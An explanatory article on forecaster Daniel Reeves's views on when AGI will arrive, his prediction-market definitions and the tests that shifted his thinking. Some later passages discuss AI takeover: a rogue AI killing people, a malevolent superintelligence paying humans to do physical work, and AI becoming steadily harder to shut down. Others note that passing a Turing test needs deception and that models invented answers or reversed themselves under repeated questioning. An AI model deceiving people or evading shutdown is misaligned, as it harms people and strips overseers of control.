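# Daniel Reeves on when AGI will arrive, and how that view has changed

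## Who Daniel Reeves is and what Reeves means by AGI

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a loose name for artificial intelligence that can do the whole range of mental work people do, rather than a single task such as playing chess. Forecasters disagree about when it will arrive, partly because they disagree about what would count. Daniel Reeves is a computer scientist who has bet publicly on the question since 2008 and writes AGI Friday, a weekly newsletter about it.

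Reeves has a doctorate in computer science, specializing in artificial intelligence, and is best known for Beeminder, a goal-tracking service whose users pledge money that they lose if they fall behind. In August 2026 he recalled on the Beeminder blog that he had bet in 2008 that human-level AI was more than ten years away. His newsletter, AGI Friday, was running by March 2025. The next month the blogger Scott Alexander included it among "new-ish AI policy substacks" in Astral Codex Ten's *Links for April 2025*, and Reeves opened a late-April issue, *We Regret To Inform You There Will Be No Tesla Robotaxis This Summer*, by welcoming the crowd of new subscribers that followed. That July he told a reader that the newsletter's biggest goal was to "encourage enough epistemic humility that all of us can update our predictions". He also creates and trades questions on the prediction market Manifold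 as "dreev", and the rules of one of them contain his fullest definition of AGI.

### How a prediction market works

In a prediction market, people bet on whether something will happen. A YES share pays 1 unit if it happens and nothing if it doesn't. If YES shares cost 0.10 and a trader thinks the true chance is 20%, each share is worth 0.20 to that trader on average, so the trader has reason to buy, which pushes the price up. A trader who thinks the chance is below 10% buys NO shares, which pushes the price down. On Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, a single purchase of 4,000 units' worth of NO took the price from 10% to 5%. The price therefore works as a running estimate of the probability, weighted towards the people willing to stake the most.

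Manifold users normally bet with play money called mana. Any user can write a question, and normally the same user settles, or "resolves", it using the criteria in its description. Manifold reports that its forecasts are, on average, within 4 percentage points of the true probability. That figure can only cover questions that have already resolved, which excludes most questions about AGI.

Reeves's Manifold question, *In what specific year will we hit AGI?*, has a separate answer for each year, and only the year in which AGI arrives resolves YES. If AGI came in 2027, the 2028 answer would resolve NO, even though AGI would still exist in 2028. The prices form a probability density, which spreads 100% across the possible years, rather than a cumulative distribution, which would give the chance of AGI by each year. Reeves changed the title to make this clearer, because traders who misread it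 might have bid the last answer, "2035+", far too high.

### The drop-in remote worker

Reeves gave two reasons for not using a simpler definition. First, AI kept acquiring abilities that he would once have thought required AGI, such as explaining jokes, writing poetry and solving problems from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. Chess had followed the same pattern decades earlier. A definition built on any one feat could force the market to resolve YES on a technicality. Second, Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about the long-term future of technology, thought AGI might arrive without radically changing the world. Reeves took that view seriously, so he didn't want to define AGI by its effects.

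His compromise was the "drop-in remote worker", a phrase he took from the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. (A commenter on the Manifold question *Will we develop Leopold's 'drop-in remote AI workers' by end of 2027?* credited the idea to the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra.) Reeves asked traders to imagine hiring someone who joins video calls, sends emails, writes code and uses any website. He counts an AI as AGI if it can do all of that at least as well as humans can.

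Reeves's definition of AGI doesn't require physical skill, unlike the one in a well-known question on the forecasting site Metaculus. That question requires one unified system to pass a hard version of the Turing test, assemble a model car from the printed instructions, average at least 90% on MMLU (a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, with no subject below 75%), and solve at least 90% of the programming problems in a set called APPS on the first try. Reeves thought these criteria were a good start, but he dropped the model car and wanted stronger tests for the rest.

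One trader posted a checklist drafted by the AI model Claude 3.7, with six criteria that included taking part in meetings and finishing at least 90% of assigned tasks. Reeves liked it but preferred something less detailed, and suggested asking whether bosses who hire for remote positions generally prefer AI to humans. He recognized that they might come to prefer AI to the cheapest and least skilled workers first, and wrote that one possible cut-off was the median college-educated native speaker in a rich country.

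In April 2025 he proposed a more demanding standard on Manifold. Anyone hiring a remote worker should prefer the AI, leaving aside legal, ethical and public-relations reasons to want a person and any need for the worker to turn up somewhere, however rarely. An employer could do better only by paying a fortune for a rare superstar or saving money by hiring someone barely literate. AI would have to cover "almost all of the Pareto frontier". A worker is on this frontier if nobody else available is both cheaper and better. This standard is considerably stricter than beating the median graduate, since many remote workers are well above the median and employers pay them accordingly.

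About a week later Reeves recommended a Google DeepMind paper as a good definition of AGI and said the remaining choice was among three of its performance levels, but didn't pick one. The paper grades AI against skilled adults: "competent" means at least as good as the median, "expert" at least the 90th percentile and "virtuoso" at least the 99th. The April wording seems closest to "expert", because it requires AI to match people who are very good but not the rare superstar.

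### Cost, speed and company claims

An AI that matches a human worker but costs more and takes longer is not AGI by Reeves's rules. If it is cheaper but slower, or faster but more expensive, the test is whether it would "commonly make sense" to use the AI instead of hiring someone. Reeves said he didn't yet know where the threshold was.

A freelance analyst might charge $400 for a market report and deliver it in one working day. An AI that produces an equally good report for $600 in two days fails Reeves's test outright. Another AI charges $40 and takes three days. If the report is due next week, nearly any employer would wait two extra days to save $360, so the slow AI is the better choice for this kind of work. But if the same AI takes three times as long as a person to answer each question on a customer-support line, callers will hang up, however low its price. Whether it meets Reeves's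 definition therefore depends on how much remote work is like the report and how much is like the phone line. If live work is a large share, employers still have a job-performance reason to hire people, and the AI falls short of the April wording even at a tenth of the price.

An AGI that a company used only internally would count, but Reeves wrote that "we won't just believe Sam Altman or whoever" (Altman runs OpenAI) and that he would err on the side of disbelief. He admitted that this rule, too, needed clarifying. A trader asked about an AI that could in principle qualify if someone fine-tuned it and ran the tests. Reeves was inclined to say that it doesn't count until somebody has packaged it into a system that meets the criteria. Both rules make a later date more likely. If a laboratory reached AGI in secret in December, and the following spring outsiders could confirm only that something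 had happened, the market might well resolve to the wrong year unless later evidence settled when the system first worked.

### What happened to the Turing test

In the original Turing test, a judge holds typed conversations with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Easy versions were no longer informative by the time Reeves was writing his rules. A trader on Manifold linked an experiment in which participants picked GPT-4.5, instructed to act human, as the real person 73% of the time. Reeves meant a much harder version that the AI researcher Matthew Barnett wrote for Metaculus. The judges have doctoral-level expertise in AI, and the human contestants have doctoral-level expertise in at least one scientific or technical field. Each interview lasts at least two hours, and both the judges and the human contestants do their best to make the AI fail.

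In an earlier version of the rules on Manifold, Reeves called passing this test "a necessary but not sufficient condition", because an AI might stay coherent for only a couple of hours, whereas people plan and solve problems over weeks or months. Reeves also reserved the right to throw out a result if the judges had spotted the AI because it was too clever or too fast.

A trader called Primer objected to the word "necessary", arguing that an AI successfully trained to be honest would admit to being an AI as soon as a judge asked, and so fail the test. Only a deceptive AI could then ever count as AGI. Reeves found the objection interesting and first answered that playing a part when asked to isn't dishonest. He then suggested that the human contestants could pretend to be silicon versions of themselves, so that everyone would "admit" to being artificial and asking wouldn't help the judges.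 Organizers could also copyedit the humans' replies, add delays to hide differences in typing speed, and forbid contestants to assert their humanity except by demonstrating it. The principle behind these measures was that judges should identify the AI only by the human abilities it lacks, and that any other way of catching it is cheating.

Primer replied that the result was a long way from a simple Turing test and that nobody would ever run it. Another trader, Haiku, had a more basic objection, that the test measures how well an AI can pass for human, which is a skill humans don't need, and that harder tests require more of it. Haiku thought an AI capable of ruling the world would almost certainly still fail if experts could study it closely enough. Traders on the 2026 question similarly argued that expert judges who know the quirks of current AI would fill the interview with trick questions.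 Many real people would fail these, they said, and the tricks would be out of date within two years.

Reeves changed the rule without fully accepting the argument. He still predicted that such problems were "patchable" and that a good Turing test could serve as a litmus test. But traders seemed to want the test to be neither necessary nor sufficient, so he rewrote the entry that way and made the remote worker the main criterion. I think the objectors had the better argument where a market is concerned. A repaired test might well measure the right thing, but a question that has to resolve in a particular year can't depend on an experiment that perhaps nobody will run.

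The remote-worker standard also drew objections. The description of the 2026 question requires a system to learn quickly and from experience, and several traders argued that an AI could do a remote job without either ability. In a later exchange on Manifold, another trader answered that a true drop-in remote worker is, if anything, harder to build, and expected continual learning to come a year or two earlier. Much depends on how long the imagined job lasts, because most offices would not want an employee who learned nothing in the first six months.

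### The same idea in the newsletter

In July 2025, in AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, Reeves defined AGI differently, as the point at which we can no longer find ways in which AI is less capable than humans. He was answering critics who doubted that there was a single human level, since AI was already far better than people at some things and far worse at others. Taken literally, this definition is stricter than the remote-worker standard, because an employer might prefer an AI that still had a few odd failings. But Reeves was talking about blatant deficiencies, and he conceded in the same issue that even adult humans don't beat chimpanzees at everything. He wrote that the threshold might be hard to date, just as it is hard to name the day on which a growing child becomes smarter than a chimp.

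One reader of AGI Friday replied that humans aren't general intelligences either, since psychologists have documented many biases that help people with natural problems and hurt them with artificial ones. Reeves thought this was a disagreement about terminology. He had been using "AGI" to mean "specifically the thing that humans are", and he granted that a perfectly general intelligence may be impossible. Another reader suggested the term "artificial human-level intelligence", which is probably a better name for what he meant.

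### Why the definition matters to a date

Suppose a forecaster expects AI to outdo the median remote worker in 2029 and nearly all remote workers in 2033. The forecaster can honestly give either year as the date AGI will arrive, depending on which standard defines it. If the definition changes from the first standard to the second, the forecast moves four years later, even though the forecaster has learned nothing new about AI.

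Reeves's revisions in the spring of 2025 had opposing effects on the AGI date. Removing the Turing test could only bring the date forward or leave it unchanged, because AGI had previously required an AI to pass the test as well as meet the remote-worker standard. One trader on the 2026 question guessed that a test of deception would make the market resolve a year or two late, because the big laboratories were training their models not to deceive people. The Pareto-frontier wording raised the remaining remote-worker standard, which could make the date later.

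The choice also came to affect other forecasts. On November 2, 2025, a moderator made Reeves's market the baseline for a separate Manifold question, *Will we get AGI before 2028?*, so that if Reeves's market resolved NO for every year through 2027, the other question would resolve NO too. During the discussion of the 2026 question, Reeves told traders that he was betting heavily on NO and asked them to bear in mind his bias towards stricter criteria.

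## What Reeves has said about when AGI will arrive

Reeves's bet against AGI before 2026 didn't commit him to any view about later years. He has written about those years several times since April 2025, mostly without giving percentages. In July 2025 he guessed that AI would overtake humans in 3 to 30 years, and in June 2026 he thought AGI within 5 years was unlikely but possible.

### The statements in date order

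Reeves's 2008 bet set only an earliest date for AGI, and no estimate of his has turned up from between that bet and the spring of 2025.

In late April 2025, he wrote in AGI Friday's *We Regret To Inform You There Will Be No Tesla Robotaxis* that AGI might "still be a relatively long way off (or not)". An OpenAI model had just mastered his own set of geometry questions, which he counted as another step towards AGI. He asked sceptics to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI would be unable to do in two years. He "kind of" agreed with anyone who answered "hold a full-time remote job", claiming only that there was a lot of uncertainty, but he would rather have argued about some earlier sign of progress. If nobody could find one, he wrote, people should admit that AGI in two years "isn't totally out of the question". By his own remote-worker test, he was in effect calling AGI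 by April 2027 unlikely but possible.

In the same issue, he compared AGI to self-driving cars. Elon Musk had been promising them "next year" or "in a couple years" since 2016, and Reeves had been arguing with him for almost as long. But Reeves thought it was even worse to mock a technology's current failures and imply that it would never work. He accused Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, of doing this with AGI.

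Reeves gave his widest estimate in July 2025, in reply to comments on the AGI Friday issue about whether intelligence has a single scale. He wrote that it was very hard to tell whether AI was 3 years or 30 away from being better and more strategic than humans at achieving outcomes in the physical world, "but probably somewhere in there". He called the low end "disturbingly plausible even if not likely". That range runs from 2028 to 2055, though he left some chance of an earlier or later date. This milestone differs slightly from the drop-in remote worker, since an AI could do most remote jobs well and still be a worse strategist than people are.

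A few weeks later, in the AGI Friday post *Zuckerberg's Meta Confusion*, Reeves discussed an essay by Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. Zuckerberg expected AI to start improving itself and reach superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond the human level, within years. Reeves called this a common opinion but didn't say whether he shared it. He said he was betting that AI was not a "hype-filled bubble", but he was talking about the industry, not about when AGI would arrive. In the comments he included "decades till AGI" in one of five arguments for staying calm and asked readers which argument was strongest, so the phrase isn't his own estimate.

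No number has turned up for the following ten months, though Reeves kept returning to the subject. In April 2026, he wrote in AGI Friday's *Call 'em Golems* that AI could soon crush humans at mathematics, as chess engines do at chess, without being AGI, but that eventually it would be AGI. He commented "Sure feels true" on some evidence published by the research group Epoch AI that AI capabilities were accelerating.

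The following month, in AGI Friday's *Teslapologetics* (2026), he revisited a remark from May 2025. He had written then that AI's skill at coding felt as if it was "on the path to AGI", and that life would start to change once AI was equally good at doing things on the internet. A year later, he found that coding had kept accelerating but that AI's ability to do things on the internet, which a drop-in remote worker would need, had not improved nearly as much.

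Reeves gave his latest estimate in early June 2026, in AGI Friday's *Copium Copitatus Omnia Copium*. Marcus had criticized Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for changing his AGI forecast from 5–10 years to 2030 plus or minus one year. (In April 2025 Reeves had praised Hassabis for sticking to the early 2030s.) Marcus thought the first forecast was right. Reeves pointed out that this made Marcus's timeline more aggressive than his own, at least at the upper end. Reeves thought that less than 5 years was "not likely but not impossible" and that more than 10 was "perfectly possible". He wrote that it felt as though AGI could happen within a few years, but that he had "learned to discount such feelings".

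These words fit quite different forecasts. One gives 25% to the first five years, 50% to the next five and 25% to everything later, with a halfway point at about the end of 2033. Another gives 10%, 40% and 50% to the same periods, with a halfway point in mid-2036. Reeves has said he bets in his own Manifold market on the year of AGI, but he gave no personal odds in its rules or in the discussion below them. The trader Primer proposed basing the market simply on when Reeves would consider AGI achieved. Reeves refused because he couldn't bet in a market that depended on his judgment alone.

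No later estimate has turned up for the months between June and December 2026, and he may have changed his mind since.

### Why the range is so wide

Part of the uncertainty comes from what Reeves calls spikiness, the unevenness of AI's abilities. In July 2025 his examples of strengths included chess and arithmetic, and his examples of weaknesses included being a useful employee, even a remote one. Progress in the strong areas is poor evidence about the weak ones, and an employer can't replace a person with AI until the weak ones are good enough.

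Suppose a remote job needs ten separate abilities, and each has a 90% chance of reaching the required level within five years. If the abilities develop independently, the chance that all ten will be ready is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If a single advance would improve all ten together, the chance is close to 90%. Two forecasters could therefore agree on the odds for every ability and still disagree greatly about when AGI will arrive.

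A reader of AGI Friday who manages software developers reported feeling about ten times as productive with AI on personal projects, partly because of years spent learning where the tools fail. This is impressive, but if an employer needs such a person to steer the AI, it is still a tool rather than a replacement for a worker.

Reeves was also unsure how much artificial neural networks have in common with brains. Both are "connectionist", meaning they consist of many simple units and learn by changing the connections between them. Larger versions of existing systems might be enough for AGI if the remaining differences are superficial, but if they are fundamental, AGI will require a new discovery, and nobody can predict when that will happen. Reeves thought the differences were probably fundamental, which, taken alone, favours the later part of his range.

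AI might also speed up its own development, and Reeves wondered whether this could compress 100 years of technological progress into 3. If AGI is 30 years of work away at today's pace, it arrives in 30 years without any speed-up. If AI doubles the pace after 10 years, AGI arrives in 20. If AI instead makes research ten times faster after 3 years, the remaining 27 years of work take 2.7, and AGI arrives in less than 6. A forecaster who can't choose among these cases has a range nearly as wide as Reeves's, even if they are certain how much work remains.

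### The critic who expected AI to keep making stupid mistakes

The reader who told Reeves that humans aren't general intelligences also argued that AI systems, however skilled they become, will still do some things that look incredibly dumb and really are bad for them. People learn to avoid their weaknesses, just as they turn on the light before entering a dark room, and the critic expected AI to learn this too. But the critic thought a system attempting something really big would get stuck on tasks it was very bad at.

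Reeves wasn't sure that they disagreed. He suggested that part of being an AGI might be being able to notice such shortcomings and fix or work around them. A superintelligence would have done this so thoroughly that humans could no longer see any shortcomings.

He also conceded that uneven abilities might reduce the danger somewhat. For example, a rogue AI might kill a lot of people but lack the foresight to see that everyone else would immediately shut it down. That failure would at least be a warning, but Reeves doubted that people would recognize it as one, because several events of the previous few years arguably should have counted as warnings and hadn't.

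Reeves thought the dispute over "general" intelligence made no difference to the risk, and he was probably right, since an AI can be dangerous long before it is good at everything. The dispute matters more for when AGI will arrive. The critic pointed out that if different kinds of intelligence remain better at different things, many of them will keep a role in the economy. Employers would then still want people for some remote work. Under the strict standard Reeves proposed on Manifold, which requires AI to do nearly all remote work, AGI would not have arrived, even if AI were already a formidable strategist.

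### The critic who expected a series of plateaus

Reeves's longest exchange was with a reader who works full time at Oregon Brain Preservation, which tries to preserve the structure of people's brains after legal death so that they might one day be revived. The reader didn't believe that intelligence has a "secret sauce" that would unlock everything else once somebody found it. The reader expected AI to improve at a plodding pace, as developers added computing power and other resources that take time to increase.

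Even a human-level AI would face limits in trying to improve itself. It would need money, energy, materials, robots and knowledge that other people keep private. It would have to deal with regulators and compete with humans and other AIs. It would also have its own alignment problem of making sure its improved versions kept its values. The critic therefore expected progress to follow a series of S-shaped curves, each rising and leveling off before growth that relied on a different resource took over.

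This is a good argument against a leap to superintelligence "within hours or days", which the critic called nearly impossible, but a weaker one about when AGI will arrive. The curve already rising in 2025 might reach human level before it flattened, or AI might need three more curves with long gaps between them. Reeves wasn't relying on a sudden leap, either. He replied that perhaps most disaster scenarios don't require one, and that progress could spin out of control if AI compressed a century of it into three years. The critic "somewhat agreed" about the compression but thought that people working with AI could probably cope. By this point they disagreed less about speed than about whether humans would stay in control.

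They also argued about where dangerous goals would come from. According to the critic, evolution had spent billions of years giving animals a drive to survive, and nobody had a reason to train that drive into an AI. Reeves agreed "for now". He then brought up AlphaGo, a program that learned to beat humans at the board game Go by playing against itself, and asked how sure anyone could be that a later AI couldn't do the same in the physical world. The obvious weakness of the analogy is that Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so a program can easily play millions of practice games, and none of this is true of running a company or a government. Reeves himself had called the real-world game "drastically more complicated" than chess. His question shows why he couldn't rule out such an AI, but it isn't evidence that one will arrive soon.

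Reeves asked for the nearest-term prediction that followed from the critic's view. The critic gave two: AI would eventually produce highly detailed, coherent videos several minutes long, perhaps in the early 2030s, and humanity would still be alive a year later. The critic was responding to a guess by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that AI may kill everyone, that videos indistinguishable from reality wouldn't appear more than a year before the end of the world. Reeves first remembered the guess as being about AGI, which would have made such videos a useful sign that AGI was close, but the critic told him Yudkowsky had meant extinction. Reeves didn't really disagree with the critic's forecast, though his confidence was low.

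In the other prediction, the critic gave a 90% chance that before January 1, 2032, no robot would be able to perfuse a dead human brain (pump fluid through its blood vessels) as competently as a trained person. Reeves was less than 90% confident but inclined to defer to the critic. He asked for a broader class of tasks or a less obscure task, and said that even berry-picking seemed barely possible for robots.

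The perfusion forecast can't settle much about AGI as Reeves defines it, because his definition leaves out physical skill. A drop-in remote worker could arrive in 2029 and the critic could still win the bet in 2032. The critic meant the forecast mainly as evidence about danger, arguing that without robots of that quality, AI would face many barriers to killing everyone, and people would have time to monitor the situation. Reeves answered with a thought experiment in which a malevolent superintelligence that exists only on the internet gets rich, pays humans for any physical work it needs, and advances robotics until it no longer needs humans.

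During this exchange, Reeves told the critic, "You're already shifting my probabilities, at least a tiny bit!" He added that if his own arguments failed to sway the critic at all, he would update again. He didn't say which probabilities had shifted or by how much. Since he had just been discussing how far he could "dial down" his fears, he may well have meant the danger from AI rather than the date of AGI.

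### How the date affects the danger

Later in the thread, Reeves added up the ways humans could lose control of AI, including some nobody can yet imagine, and put the risk of disaster at "plausibly well above 10%" if AGI arrives soon. If it is decades away, which he called "also totally possible", safety research may have time to catch up. He didn't say how likely AGI was to arrive soon, so the 10% isn't his estimate of the total risk.

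A wide range of possible arrival dates is little comfort because most of the danger comes from the early ones. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI has a 20% chance of coming soon and that disaster follows in 15% of those cases. The total risk is then at least 0.2 × 0.15, or 3%, even if AGI would be perfectly safe in every other case. Moving the far end of the range from 30 years to 60 wouldn't lower that 3% unless early AGI also became less likely. Reeves made a similar point without the arithmetic when he wrote that a threat doesn't have to be particularly likely to be scary.

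Reeves was far from the most pessimistic person in these discussions. On Manifold, Primer put the probability of doom by 2040 above 50%. Reeves told the brain-preservation critic that he could think of only one person, Yudkowsky, who seemed to consider catastrophe so likely and so close that preserving brains was a poor investment. Reeves admired the critic's work, which can succeed only if civilization lasts long enough to revive anyone.

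Reeves thought slow progress wouldn't remove the risk. He described a world in which AI takes over more and more of the economy. People can still shut it down, but doing so keeps getting harder, and they keep finding more reasons not to. Eventually it becomes impossible, though nobody can tell at the time when that happens. The planet might not become uninhabitable for decades after that, or even centuries, although Reeves thought centuries unlikely.

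The critic argued instead that if AI advances gradually, people can wait for threats to appear in partial form and deal with them then, and an American or Western pause in AI development would do harm. That is reasonable if the early signs are clear and switching AI off remains easy. In Reeves's scenario, the signs are ambiguous and people slowly lose the ability to switch AI off, so waiting does harm that nobody notices until later. Neither had a test that could show which view was right. Reeves proposed that they keep looking for nearer-term disagreements that would affect whether to support a pause or a limit on the computing power used for training.

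## The tests that changed Reeves's mind

Reeves gives wide ranges for when AGI will arrive, partly because his signs of AGI have repeatedly proved unreliable. Several times he has named an ability that he thought only an AGI could have, which he calls "AGI-complete", and then AI acquired it while remaining unfit for most remote jobs.

When this happens, AGI might be closer than he thought, or the ability might have been a poor test, depending on what he believed beforehand. If he believed that anything able to explain jokes must be an AGI, then an AI that explains jokes but plainly isn't an AGI proves him wrong, and its success is little evidence about when AGI will arrive. If he believed only that an AGI must be able to reason about simple shapes, then an AI that learns to do this has met one requirement, so AGI is somewhat more likely to arrive soon.

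The size of the change depends on the obstacles that remain. The job that needs ten independent abilities, each 90% likely to be ready within five years, has about a 35% chance of having all ten by then. If AI masters one of them tomorrow, that chance rises only to 0.9^9, or 39%. But if that success also shows that developers have a method that works for the other nine, raising each one's chance from 90% to 95%, the chance of having all ten rises to 63%.

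A trader on Reeves's Manifold question *Superhuman mathematical problem solving before 2030, assuming no AGI yet?* complained that the criteria for AGI kept changing. Another trader, David Higgs, answered that people had always used AGI to mean roughly human intelligence, and that the narrow abilities they expected to be bottlenecks had turned out to be easier. Reeves agreed, and said he was looking for the simplest sufficient condition for AGI and kept learning that candidates such as chess and explaining jokes weren't enough.

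This is a fair defence of the definition, but a forecaster should still trust each new candidate test less after the last few have failed. The drop-in remote worker test avoids this problem because Reeves made it the definition of AGI rather than a sign of something else. But it gives no warning, because AGI will already have arrived by the time AI passes.

### Jokes and common sense

Reeves wrote in the rules of the mathematics question that until 2022 he was sure commonsense reasoning and explaining jokes would require AGI. This was plausible because jokes can be about anything, so an AI seemed to need to know about nearly everything to explain them. In one old joke, a patient tells a doctor that he has broken his arm in two places, and the doctor tells him to stop going to those places. To explain it, an AI has to notice two meanings of "places", know which one the patient intended, and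 know that a doctor would normally treat the fracture.

AI learned to explain jokes but still couldn't replace most office workers, so Reeves had to give up his belief that this ability was enough for AGI. Unlike the ability to explain jokes, common sense is something a remote worker needs all day, so progress there removed a real obstacle, even though the original test was too easy.

### Shapes on a piece of paper

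Reeves's next test used elementary but confusing geometry problems. He ran two questions on whether AI would be able to solve them in 2024, a general one and a strict one that allowed only a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Accrue's *Markets by Daniel Reeves*, which lists his questions and their prices, gives last prices of 5% for the general version and 4% for the strict one. Both have resolved, probably to NO given those low prices.

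A made-up example shows what can make such a problem confusing. A square has corners A, B, C and D in order, and M is the midpoint of side AB. A line from M to C and another from B to D cut the square into 4 pieces, because they cross inside it. If the second line goes from A to C instead, there are only 3 pieces, because the lines meet only at a corner. Anyone can see this by drawing it, but the two versions will look nearly identical to an AI that handles only the words and doesn't keep track of where the lines are.

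Reeves cared about these failures because he thought they happened when an AI lacked a coherent model of the world, or even of a "mini world" of shapes on paper. In late April 2025 he reported in AGI Friday that OpenAI's o4-mini-high had "saturated" his personal set of problems, meaning it did too well for the set to measure further progress. He challenged readers to confuse it with spatial questions, including ones they would need pencil and paper to solve. He called the model's success "a big deal" because only six months earlier such failures had seemed central to the claim that AGI was a long way off.

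He was right to treat this as evidence that AGI was closer. Sceptics had argued that an AI unable to solve these puzzles couldn't be close to AGI, and that argument no longer applied, though nobody had said that solving them would make an AI an AGI. The model arrived less than four months after the deadline in his 2024 questions, so a trader who had bet NO would have won despite being wrong about how long the weakness would last.

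The weakness may not have disappeared completely. A trader on the mathematics question posted a simple puzzle about circles, apparently the first that came to mind, and reported that another OpenAI model, o3, gave the same wrong answer on every try. Reeves wrote that when AI solved mathematical problems, its understanding felt "deep and genuine", but at other times it failed in ways no human could. He thought these failures were becoming less common.

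### Egregious errors

The economist Tyler Cowen drew a much stronger conclusion from the same generation of models, saying of o3, "I think it is AGI, seriously." According to Axios' *Advanced AI gets more unpredictable* (2025), o3 came top in a study of financial analysis but was accurate only 48.3% of the time. OpenAI found that o3 made up answers more than twice as often as its predecessor, o1, on one common accuracy test.

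Reeves asked on Manifold whether o3 made egregious errors. He later asked the same about GPT-5-Thinking, which came out after AI had passed his geometry test, but limited the question to text-only queries to exclude trouble with reading pictures. Both questions have resolved. Their last prices on Accrue were 99% and 95%, so traders were almost certain that both models made such errors.

The result depends on what counts as egregious. Scott Alexander wrote a fairly precise definition for his own similar Manifold question, on whether Gary Marcus will still be able to trip up chatbots in 2028. It resolves YES if Marcus, or someone in his role, can find three extremely obvious questions that an average teenager could certainly answer but that a leading chatbot gets wrong at least half the time. Bizarre tricks that resemble hacking don't count. The market probability was 43% in October 2025.

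Traders still had a lot to argue about. One said that chatbots invented new pieces during chess games, and another replied that he had done the same as a teenager playing blindfold. Someone pointed out that an AI could avoid some well-known mistakes, such as miscounting the letters in "strawberry", by writing a short program, but someone else answered that it might not do so unless the user told it to.

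They also discussed the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Marcus had claimed that a bright and patient seven-year-old could solve it with eight discs. A trader called Isaac King tried this and made no mistakes, but found it tedious and thought that few teenagers would sit through ten or twelve discs. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2^n − 1 moves, so eight discs need 255 moves and twelve need 4,095. A solver with a 99.9% chance of getting each move right has about a 77% chance of finishing eight discs without an error, and less than a 2% chance with twelve. Failure at twelve discs therefore doesn't show that the solver has misunderstood the puzzle.

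A question about whether a model ever makes egregious errors also can't show how much rarer they have become. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* found at least one major incorrect claim in 22.0% of o3's answers and 4.8% of GPT-5-Thinking's. That is a large improvement, and yet someone who checked 100 answers from the better model would still expect to find about five with a major error. (A major factual error needn't be an egregious one, and a model can also make an egregious error in reasoning without getting any facts wrong.)

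Such failures still occurred in the summer of 2026. *Confidently Wrong about Elementary Logic* (2026) describes a July exchange with a paid version of ChatGPT about a disjunctive syllogism, an argument of the form "A or B; not A; therefore B". When the user repeatedly asked whether the argument was sound, ChatGPT changed its answer from a qualified yes to no and back to yes, with no new relevant information. This is only one conversation, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs.

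For Reeves's purposes, how often AI makes errors matters more than whether it makes any. Employers hire people who make mistakes, including stupid ones, as long as they make few and usually notice them. The error markets are good evidence against Cowen's claim that AGI had already arrived, but they provide little evidence about whether it will take another 3 years or 30.

### Superhuman mathematics

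Reeves's mathematics question sets a far higher standard than the geometry problems. He asks readers to imagine that AI can solve any problem that fits on a piece of paper and can be solved by a team of Fields medallists (winners of the most prestigious prize in mathematics). Until recently, he wrote, he would have predicted that this required AGI. If an AI that fell short of human general intelligence could do it, that would be "another big update" for him.

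The AI must max out every mathematics benchmark, including FrontierMath, win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and ace the Putnam, a contest for university students. By October 2025, Reeves had added a note that AI had reached the Olympiad's gold-medal standard that summer. Each problem must fit on one page. It may cite any peer-reviewed mathematics paper as background, but not an impenetrable book put online to get around the page limit. The AI must also beat the best humans on cost and speed, though its developer needn't release it to the public.

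Failures caused by trick questions don't count. The harder case is an AI that solves a famous open problem but routinely fails at problems amateurs can solve. Reeves would then ask whether a human with the same abilities would be the greatest mathematician of all time, or at least the greatest raw prodigy.

He added the second option because the question excludes "research taste", the ability to tell which problems are worth working on, and requires the AI to be superhuman only at answering questions. One trader, Nathan Wei, thought this was too generous. He imagined an AI that wrote 300 papers for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, by constructing counterexamples to conjectures. By some measures it might be the greatest mathematician ever, but Wei thought it would be "stupid" to resolve YES if human mathematicians weren't obsolete. Reeves replied that problem solving was in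 the title. Reeves had the better case, but the exclusion makes a YES less informative about AGI, because many remote jobs involve choosing what to work on.

Wei also thought that 4.5 years was far too short. He agreed that AI's results so far were impressive, but said everyone had known that some types of olympiad problem would be easy for it. He pointed out that people had reached the Moon in 1969 and still hadn't been to Mars. A trader called Dominic replied that in two years AI had gone from guessing on an easier contest to an average score on the US olympiad. He expected mathematics to be especially suited to rapid progress because an AI can check its own work automatically.

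Reeves first said he was too clueless to bet, then decided that a probability of 50% was too high and that he would "dive in after all". He didn't give an exact probability of his own. He promised to be open about his thinking and to let someone else make the final decision if necessary.

### How to read a conditional price

In the September 2025 copy of *Superhuman mathematical problem solving before 2030, assuming no AGI yet?*, the price was 18%. It was 19% in October 2025 and 26% in June 2026. These prices estimate the chance that AI will be superhuman at mathematics before 2030 if AGI doesn't arrive first, not the overall chance. If AGI does arrive first, the question resolves N/A and traders get their stakes back, so they can ignore that possibility when trading.

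If AGI arrives first in 200 of 1,000 possible futures, its arrival cancels the market in those 200 and leaves 800. At a price of 26%, traders expect superhuman mathematics to arrive in time in 208 of the 800. Someone who buys a YES share for 0.26 gains 0.74 in those 208 futures and loses 0.26 in the other 592, so they break even on average. The overall chance of a YES is therefore 208 in 1,000, or about 21%. The chance of superhuman mathematics by any route is between 21% and 41%, depending on how many of the 200 AGI futures include it.

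A conditional price can also move in misleading ways. Suppose news about AI convinces traders that AGI will come first in 100 of the 208 YES futures. That leaves 108 YES futures out of 700, and the price falls to 15%, even though traders expect faster progress. If the news instead affects 100 of the 592 NO futures, the price rises to 30%, although nobody has become more confident that AI will master mathematics before AGI. The rise from 19% to 26% probably reflects progress in mathematics during those months, but the prices alone can't prove it.

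### "Just a matter of time"

By December 2025, Reeves was "gradually concluding" that AI would eventually master all of mathematics. In AGI Friday's *Like Chess and Go, All of Math Is About To Fall*, he proposed a rule that AI will beat humans at any task with sufficiently clear success criteria. This conclusion had no deadline, so it is consistent with his earlier view that 50% was too high.

OpenAI had just announced that its model GPT-5.2 had done all the intellectual work for a paper that solved an open problem. Reeves wasn't inclined to take the company's word for it. Earlier that month, the quantum-computing expert Scott Aaronson had at first thought a supposedly AI-generated physics paper looked good, then concluded it was worthless after someone examined it more closely. But Reeves made "a pretty strong prediction" that genuine cases would come within a couple of years.

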